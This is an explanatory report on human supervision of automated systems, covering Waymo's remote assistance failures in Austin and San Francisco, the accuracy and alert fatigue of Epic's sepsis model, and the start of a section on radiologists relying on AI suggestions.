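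Customers who replace one of these cars with the new model go back to a Level 2 system, which helps them on many more roads but requires them to watch the road whenever it is on.

Other carmakers have also hesitated. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited interest from buyers, according to S&P Global (2026). China's industry ministry, by contrast, conditionally approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. The Changan model may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing, and the model from BAIC's Arcfox brand at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing.

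Reports differ on what Mercedes will do next. Motor1 says that it plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4. Auto.cz cites the company's head of driver assistance, who said in June that Mercedes was not giving up on Level 3. Auto.cz also describes a new version for speeds of up to 130 km/h and more kinds of weather, but gives no date for it. Burzer does not expect Level 4 until after 2030 in Mercedes cars that customers can buy.

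## Waymo's remote assistants: supervising driverless cars from a distance

Nobody in a Level 4 car has to be ready to take over, but the companies that run these cars still employ people to assist the cars remotely. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at a time, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Two events the previous winter exposed different weaknesses. In Austin, an agent gave a car a wrong answer, and in San Francisco, so many cars sent requests for help at once that the agents fell behind.

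### Advice and remote driving

The car drives itself, and when its software can't interpret something with confidence, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents. An available agent with the right training looks at the scene, answers and returns to the pool. Some questions are as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty, while others require the agent to suggest a path around an obstacle. The car controls its own steering and brakes throughout, and it can reject the advice.

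A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes and accelerates the car in real time. Delay is a serious problem because the driver reacts to a picture that is already out of date. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites 2019 research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 40 mph, a car travels more than 5 metres in that time.

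Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Waymo says its typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Both delays are short compared with the seconds an agent needs to look and reply, and the car doesn't rely on the agent to avoid collisions.

Some companies also let remote staff move cars in limited cases. Tesla's agents may drive a stranded robotaxi at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used it only in training.

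A car that waits in its lane for an agent to reply would obstruct traffic until somebody answered. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, requires a lorry to stay safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the motorway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

Unlike the lone operator in Uber's test car, Waymo's agents do not watch a car for mistakes. This spares them hours of monitoring in which almost nothing happens, but the software has to detect when it is uncertain, so agents get no chance to correct an error it makes with high confidence.

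### The school bus in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The road had no central divider, and it was daylight with clear weather.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events from video. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed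 by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published them in March. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) went beyond the agency's findings in its headline. The agent's answer was wrong, and the car moved after receiving it, but the investigators have not explained why the agent gave that answer or how much the software relied on it.

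A separate software fault had already caused some Waymo cars to pass school buses. Waymo described it to the road safety regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how they predicted what others would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

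The Austin event came eight weeks later and may have had a different cause from the earlier ones, since a car that sends an agent a question about the signals is at least uncertain about them. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate, and said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not said how many of the incidents involved an agent.

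Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the company's cars pass thousands of school buses safely every week and do better around them than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports his statement and at least two dozen violations by Waymo's cars in Austin, where Peña said human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 a year. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, roughly estimates that Waymo's violation rate might be ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus, which neither side gives.

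### Why might the agent have answered "No"?

The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or thought, so the explanations below are inferences from the known facts.

The agent may have had a poor view. The stop arms were on the driver's side of the bus, which faced the Waymo car's half of the road, but passing cars could have briefly hidden them. Flashing lights are also dark part of the time, so they could appear unlit in a still picture or a brief glance. Transmission delay is a less likely explanation. The bus was stationary, and its arms were out both before the question and after the answer, so a picture a second or two old would have shown the same thing.

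The wording of the question may also have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" could answer either. It also leaves out what the car will do next. If the wording were "The car will now pass this bus. Are its lights off and its stop arms folded?", the agent would know the consequence and have to look for the arms. An "I can't tell" option would also help, if the agent did not already have one.

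Four cars had driven past the bus by the time the agent answered. Their drivers were breaking the law, as thousands of others in Austin had done before them, but someone who had just joined the scene could reasonably take the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading.

The agent also had little time to develop situation awareness. Unlike Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in early to prepare, a remote agent enters a scene already under way and usually leaves within seconds. Waymo assesses agents on both accuracy and handling time. Speed matters when a car is blocking a street, but measuring it could discourage agents from double-checking.

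### Should the car have acted on the answer?

Waymo and the other companies say their cars can reject unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin event casts doubt on this. The objection is reasonable, though the software may be better at checking some kinds of advice than others. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is in the way, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. An answer about a bus's signals is harder to check, because the car requested help only after its own software had failed to resolve the question.

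The car had stopped, so it still had some evidence of its own to weigh against the agent's answer. In an invented example, the software estimates a 90 percent chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98 percent of the time. In 1,000 such stops, 900 buses have active signals, and agents wrongly answer "No" for 18 of them. The other 100 buses have no active signals, and agents correctly answer "No" for 98. The car therefore receives 116 "No" answers, and in 18 of those cases, or about 16 percent, children may be crossing.

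One agent's answer is therefore not enough when the car has strong evidence against it, even if the agent is nearly always right. Requiring two agents to agree would reduce the risk to less than half a percent in this example if their mistakes were independent, but two people looking at the same blurred picture might well make the same mistake.

A simpler rule would be for the car to wait until its own sensors detect that the arms have folded. Some of these waits would be unnecessary, but they would be short, and passing a bus wrongly could kill a child. But a car that never moves without certainty creates a different problem, which had occurred in San Francisco three weeks earlier.

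### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car would occasionally request confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion.

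The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers, counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a city hearing on the blackout describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figure probably refers to stops rather than cars, because a single car can stop several times and Fortune reported that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city.

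People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. At the hearing in March 2026, it apologised and said a surge in requests had slowed its agents and its hotline for emergency services.

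Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having difficulty. But the software contributed by generating the requests.

### How a backlog grows

This example is invented, because Waymo has not published its staffing or request rates for that day. Suppose ten agents handle questions about traffic signals, and each question takes 30 seconds. Together, the agents can answer 20 questions a minute. On an ordinary evening, cars send 12 questions a minute, so the agents are busy 60 percent of the time.

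Then the power fails and cars send 30 requests a minute. The agents still answer 20, so the backlog grows by ten every minute.

| Minutes after the power fails | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |

If the power returns after half an hour and demand drops back to 12 requests a minute, the agents can answer only eight requests from the backlog each minute. They need about 37 more minutes to clear it.

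A real queue would grow more slowly than the one in the example, because a waiting car doesn't send the same question again and Waymo says its cars usually resolve a question before an agent answers. But Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, observed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stationary robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free certain cars first. He also suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral. If harder questions raised the average handling time in the example from 30 to 45 seconds, capacity would fall from 20 requests a minute to about 13.

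### Why averages mislead

The ten agents in the example would be enough if cars requested help independently of one another. Some minutes would still be busier than others by chance. But with an average of 12 requests a minute, more than 20 would arrive in only about 1 percent of minutes, and the agents would soon catch up. Thirty or more would arrive in roughly one minute in 100,000.

A power cut breaks the assumption that cars will need help independently of one another. The cars run the same software and meet the same unusual condition, so they all need help at once. Human drivers also handle dark traffic signals badly, but each decides what to do without waiting for the same small group of remote assistants.

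This risk grows with the fleet. When requests are independent, a larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spare agents, because the ups and downs in demand partly cancel out. A company could therefore see its agents idle for much of the day and reasonably decide to assign more cars to each. But with ten times as many cars on the road, a power cut produces ten times as many requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

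Waymo's main correction was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer questions to remote agents. This addresses the cause of the backlog but also removes a human check, and the public can't judge whether the change is worthwhile without knowing how often agents had caught a mistake. Hospitals face a similar choice when alarms outnumber the staff who can respond. Waymo also told the hearing that it had started to sort problems by priority and had given hotline staff more training.

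In Smith's view, a car that keeps moving safely while it waits for remote help, or gets itself to a safe place, fits the definition of Level 4. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably closer to Level 3, because it needs a person to finish the job.

Information about power cuts won't help when something else stops many cars at once. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, heavy traffic in San Francisco held up Waymo cars until their batteries ran down, and crews had to tow them, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

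### How many cars can one person supervise?

Bogg and Birrell, whose research the Assembly Committee on Transportation summarises, found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to seven each. Situation awareness and decisions were best with five. People could handle brief surges of up to nine before they began to miss cases that needed intervention. They also did worse with only three, because they mistook normal driving for a fault and intervened too often.

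California lawmakers considered requiring at least one remote assistant or driver for every five robotaxis. Waymo has 70 agents for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Under the proposal, a fleet of that size would need 600 agents if every car were in service. The study doesn't directly support the comparison, because its participants watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's agents answer queries sent by cars they have not been watching.

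The figure of 43 cars per agent also overstates the load, because many cars are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 an hour. If cars average 15 to 20 mph while moving, 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. But fewer than 70 agents are available for any particular question, because the 70 include specialists who deal with crashes and emergency services, and agents may answer only the types of request they have qualified for.

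The ratio of cars to agents matters most when many cars need help at once. If every car asks at the same time, the longest wait is roughly the number of cars per agent multiplied by the time each request takes. At 30 seconds a request, the last car waits two and a half minutes with five cars per agent, and more than 21 minutes with 43. Keeping one agent for every five cars would be expensive, and most agents would have little to do on an ordinary day. Fewer agents could achieve much the same result if the cars could clear the road without help or the company suspended its service early.

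### What the companies told the Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. The table combines the companies' letters with follow-up answers that Markey's office published.

| Company | Where its agents work | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can agents drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
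| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140; at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often agents help their cars. Markey also asked about crashes and near misses that remote assistance had contributed to, and Motional said it had none. Waymo withheld its incident records, its ratio of agents to vehicles and its operating limits as confidential. Its letter, dated 17 February, does not mention the wrong answer in Austin five weeks earlier.

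Waymo argued that people can learn little about its cars from the number of requests, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent replies. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but it doesn't apply to the number of answers that changed what a car did, or to the share of those answers that were wrong. Waymo must have some of this information, since it grades agents on accuracy and immediately withdraws their certification after a mistake.

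Markey's office criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules, tests them for drugs, and leaves the most complex cases to staff in the United States. Familiarity with American school buses could matter for a question like the one in Austin, but the agent who answered that question was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not by itself have prevented the error.

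The companies also described how they manage tired or distracted agents. May Mobility gives a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's shifts last 12 hours. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor and retrains agents every six months. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance programme, and TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme followed the industry's recommended practice. These measures and the audit do not show how accurately agents answer a particular type of question.

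In its defence, Waymo pointed out that over its first 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is a strong argument for the service as a whole, even if an agent occasionally gives a wrong answer. But the figure covers only serious crashes, so it excludes incidents in which a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone or holds up an ambulance.

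### New rules

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless cars to answer an emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official request. The industry argued that lawmakers should see how such rules worked before setting staffing ratios. The bill no longer included the proposed ratio of one to five by July, when the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance analyzed it in *SB 1246* (2026).

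Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) sets out its main requirements, most of which apply from July 2028:

- Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could take place at once.
- They must send a technician immediately when a car is immobilised or blocks traffic, and tell local authorities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure.
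- A car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes can cost its company up to $10,000.
- Remote drivers must work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

The first requirement addresses the surge that overwhelmed Waymo, because it refers to the maximum and not the average. But a company could have enough communications capacity without enough staff to answer. The last requirement covers remote drivers, so it seems to leave Waymo free to keep agents in the Philippines who only give advice.

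Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that companies there will need a licence and an emergency response plan. In July, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services and told them to make fixing it a priority. A bill introduced in Congress in August would require a hotline staffed 24 hours a day and national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, but Congress is unlikely to act on it this session.

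## The Epic sepsis alert: when most alarms are false

Hospital staff can get more alarms than they have time to check on an ordinary shift. Some of these alarms come from software that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. The best-known example in the United States is a model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about seven in eight of its alarms were false.

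Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner they start, but early signs such as fever and confusion also occur in many other illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4 percent increase in mortality. If that increase is relative, a patient's 10 percent risk of dying would rise to 10.4 percent after one hour's delay and about 12.7 percent after six.

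Epic's software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for every patient about four times an hour. It uses information already in the record, such as age, diagnoses, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and medication. The score ranks patients by risk, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60 percent chance of sepsis. When the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert appears on the screen of a nurse or doctor, who decides whether the patient needs tests, treatment or nothing.

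### The Michigan study

The researchers applied Epic's original model to 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. That gives a sensitivity of 33 percent, a specificity of 83 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. For 1,000 stays, the numbers are roughly these:

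| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Clinicians gave antibiotics on time to about 17 of the 22 patients with true alarms. Staff would therefore have had to check 181 patients to find five whose treatment was late. The researchers inferred this workload from the scores rather than observing it, because Michigan showed the alerts on only two hospital units.

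The researchers also measured discrimination, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors are about to do.

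*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study at the same hospital, tested how much this mattered. It calculated the original model's accuracy three times for 77,582 hospital stays, each time excluding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
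| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sepsis test or treatment order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance before clinicians suspected sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful. It may have performed worse then partly because the record holds little information early in a stay. But in 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so they learned nothing new from many of the model's correct alarms.

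### Epic's reply and the revised model

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a threshold suited to a rapid response team, which wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes Epic as saying that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. These are the five per 1,000 mentioned above. The researchers weighed the benefit Epic claimed against the 6,971 alarms needed to find these patients.

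The objection about the threshold has some merit, but Michigan's setting of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. EHRIntelligence reported on a study in which higher thresholds of 8 to 10 produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases. The alarms also came late, a median of 68 to 145 minutes after clinicians had first acted on a suspected infection.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company replaced its definition of sepsis with an international one, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. It also replaced its fixed-weight formula with a set of decision trees that each hospital can train on its own patients.

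The revised model is clearly better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 patient visits and stays at four American health systems. Discrimination, which measures how well a model separates patients with sepsis from those without it, was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When thresholds were set to detect 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new model's alarms were true, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the old model's.

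Most alarms were therefore still false. The score needed to detect 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria within an hour, before their blood count results were available. The new model gives no reliable score without those results.

The hospitals were using the new alerts during the study, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large distortion less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model without showing its alerts to clinicians at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern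 United States. Their result was in the same range. When the model detected 60 percent of cases, 20 percent of its alarms were true.

In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

### Moving the threshold

The Mass General Brigham study covered 198,494 visits and stays, most of them emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Sepsis occurred in 2.9 percent of all visits and stays. The table applies the study's results to 10,000 patients. The lower threshold, a score of 9, best balanced sensitivity and specificity by a standard statistical rule.

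| | Score of 9 | Higher threshold, detecting 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 242 | 176 |
| False alarms | About 1,870 | About 700 |
| Missed cases | 52 | 118 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 11% | 20% |

Raising the threshold avoids about 1,170 false alarms and misses 66 more cases, or one more missed case for every 18 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who checks the alarms. A team with no other duties could work through 2,100 alarms, but busy nurses might respond better to 900. Epic was right that different users may need different thresholds. But no threshold solves the problem of false alarms, because even at very high scores fewer than half of the alarms were true.

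### Why rarer sepsis makes alarms worse

Sepsis occurred in 6.6 percent of the stays in the 2021 study. At a hospital where it occurred in only 2 percent, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would detect about 7 of the 20 sepsis cases among 1,000 patients. It would also raise false alarms for 167 of the other 980. Staff would get nearly as many alarms as at Michigan (174 compared with 181), but only 4 percent would be true, compared with 12 percent at Michigan.

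Real hospitals don't follow this calculation exactly, because specificity also depends on the patients. At MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common as at Michigan in the 2026 comparison, yet 20 percent of the revised model's alarms were true there, compared with 13 percent at Michigan. Many of MetroHealth's patients came to the emergency department briefly and were easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. Michigan's patients stayed longer and probably included more people whose other illnesses produce similar readings. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the original model also performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A hospital therefore can't predict the model's accuracy from its sepsis rate alone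 and has to measure it on its own patients.

### Why staff ignore alerts

The figures so far count each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. Per patient, there were 6 false alarms for every true one. When they instead checked the score every hour and counted an alarm as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, there were 24 false alarms for every true one.

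The second measure is strict, since a warning ten hours ahead could still be useful, but it is closer to what staff experience. Hospitals often reduce interruptions by muting further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. At Tufts, simulated eight-hour muting lowered the model's discrimination from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance, probably because an early false alarm about a patient can mute a later true one.

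Users of most alert systems respond to only 6 to 45 percent of alerts unless the hospital assigns staff to handle them, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022). A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites one large health system where staff acknowledged 13 percent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

Low response rates, which researchers often call alert fatigue, can have two causes. Staff may dismiss alerts by habit, without looking at the patient or the score. Or they may have learned that the alerts rarely add new information and decided to spend their time elsewhere, which is a reasonable response to a poor alarm. A hospital could tell the difference by comparing how often staff dismiss true and false alarms. Staff are using their judgement if they mostly dismiss the false ones, and are probably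 acting by habit if they dismiss both equally often. The 13 percent figure doesn't show which cause applies, and some staff may have checked the patient without clicking on the alert.

A choice that is reasonable for a nurse can still be bad for the hospital. If each check took five minutes, then with the 2021 figures staff would spend about 15 hours on 181 alarms to find five patients whose antibiotics were late, or three hours per patient. A hospital might consider that worthwhile and pay someone to do it. A nurse with a full ward doesn't have the time, and more training about sepsis wouldn't change that.

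People in the gauge experiments became complacent and stopped checking equipment because it usually worked, whereas hospital staff stop reading alarms because they are usually wrong. Improving a sepsis model could therefore make staff more willing to respond to its alarms but less likely to look for the cases it misses.

### Two systems designed around the staff

Johns Hopkins University developed a sepsis warning system called TREWS with advice from the doctors and nurses who would use it. These clinicians could adjust the alert's sensitivity to their patients and question the developers about design choices. They also wanted to be able to confirm an alarm at the bedside, so the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting, even though this meant less advance warning.

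Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 of these clinicians. None fully understood how the software worked, but this did not bother them much. They had learned to trust it by seeing how it performed with different patients and by hearing colleagues recommend it. One doctor called the hospital's previous alert "irritating" because it kept prompting for a blood test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. Several worried that colleagues would rely on TREWS and stop assessing patients for themselves.

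The University of California San Diego introduced a different system, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in December 2022. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues explain in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) that COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, who open patients' records more often than doctors do. A doctor in these departments may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and would not see an alert until opening that patient's record. If a patient's data differ too much from its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and does not raise an alarm.

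| | TREWS | COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Five hospitals | Two emergency departments |
| Who responds | Doctors and nurses | Nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor |
| What they must do | Enter an evaluation of the patient | Choose a response, such as "Will Notify MD Immediately" or "No Infection Suspected" |
| Number of alerts | 31,591, about 7 per 100 visits and stays | 235 a month, or 1.65 per nurse |
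| Response | 89% evaluated, 73% within three hours | 94% acknowledged; nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% |

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. The figure for Epic's original model was 12 percent, but the two are not directly comparable because the clinicians had seen the TREWS alarm, while the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to records. Both systems produced few alerts, gave them to someone who could act, and required a specific reply. These features could each have contributed to the high response rates, and the studies don't separate their effects. Choosing a reply takes only a click, so a response doesn't prove that the nurse examined the patient.

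### Did fewer patients die?

The TREWS study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in the five hospitals. The system had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (18.7 percent in relative terms) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours.

The study therefore compares patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not, rather than hospitals with and without TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously infected. Patients on a well-staffed shift would probably do better even without an alert, which would make TREWS look more effective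 than it is. According to HealthDay, when the US Food and Drug Administration cleared TREWS in May 2026, Johns Hopkins said the system had reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent in dozens of hospitals. Supporting that claim requires a comparison with similar patients at hospitals that did not use TREWS.

The COMPOSER study compared periods before and after the alerts began. Mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5 percent afterwards, compared with the 11.4 percent predicted by a statistical model for the same period without the alerts. Boussina and colleagues estimate that this difference amounts to 22 lives saved in five months. But actual mortality before the alerts was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

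An alert can also distort a before-and-after study by changing who counts as having sepsis. If 10 of 100 sepsis patients die, and an alert then leads doctors to diagnose 20 milder cases who would have survived anyway, mortality falls from 10 to 8.3 percent without anyone being saved. The San Diego departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the alerts and 7.9 after. The later period was mostly winter and early spring, and patients were about as ill as before when sepsis began, so milder cases may not explain the result. A randomised comparison over the same months would have dealt with both problems.

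### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials have had mixed results. Boussina and colleagues cite one in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays, but its 142 patients were too few to measure an effect on mortality precisely. In a larger group of hospital studies reviewed in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Scott and colleagues found no material effect on the sepsis outcomes they measured. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises a trial in Thailand in which 68 percent of sepsis patients got antibiotics within an hour with an alert, compared with about 60 percent under usual care.

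Epic's original model also did well in a randomised trial in MetroHealth's emergency department, despite its record at Michigan. Patients whose clinicians saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, which may have sped up treatment. The model may also suit emergency patients better than those already in hospital. The trial was small and at one centre, but it shows that a model with many false alarms can still help if staff can act on the true ones.

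A 2026 trial tested feedback instead of alarms. Software based on large language models checked doctors' sepsis care against a national standard and notified them soon afterwards of what they had missed. According to Clairyon (2026), the company that sells both this software and COMPOSER, care met the standard in 82.9 percent of cases with feedback and 70.1 percent without. The announcement gives no figures for deaths. This feedback comes too late for the patient concerned, but it doesn't interrupt anyone during treatment.

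The large 2026 evaluations of the revised Epic model measured accuracy, not survival, and Dutta and colleagues call for research on whether it helps patients. Organisations that still use the original version could find out by switching their wards to the new alerts in random order and comparing deaths, treatment times and unnecessary antibiotics.

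## Mammography: the same pairing fails in an experiment and succeeds in a trial

Hospital staff often ignored sepsis alerts that were usually wrong. Radiologists who read mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, can make the opposite mistake and follow software that is usually right even when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when a suggestion said to come from AI was right, but only 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers and did 44 percent less reading than radiologists without it. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things.

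### Twelve wrong suggestions

Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a category from a standard scale called BI-RADS. The category largely determines what happens next, although it is not a diagnosis.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Harmless finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably harmless | Another scan in about six months |
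| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Very likely cancer | Biopsy |

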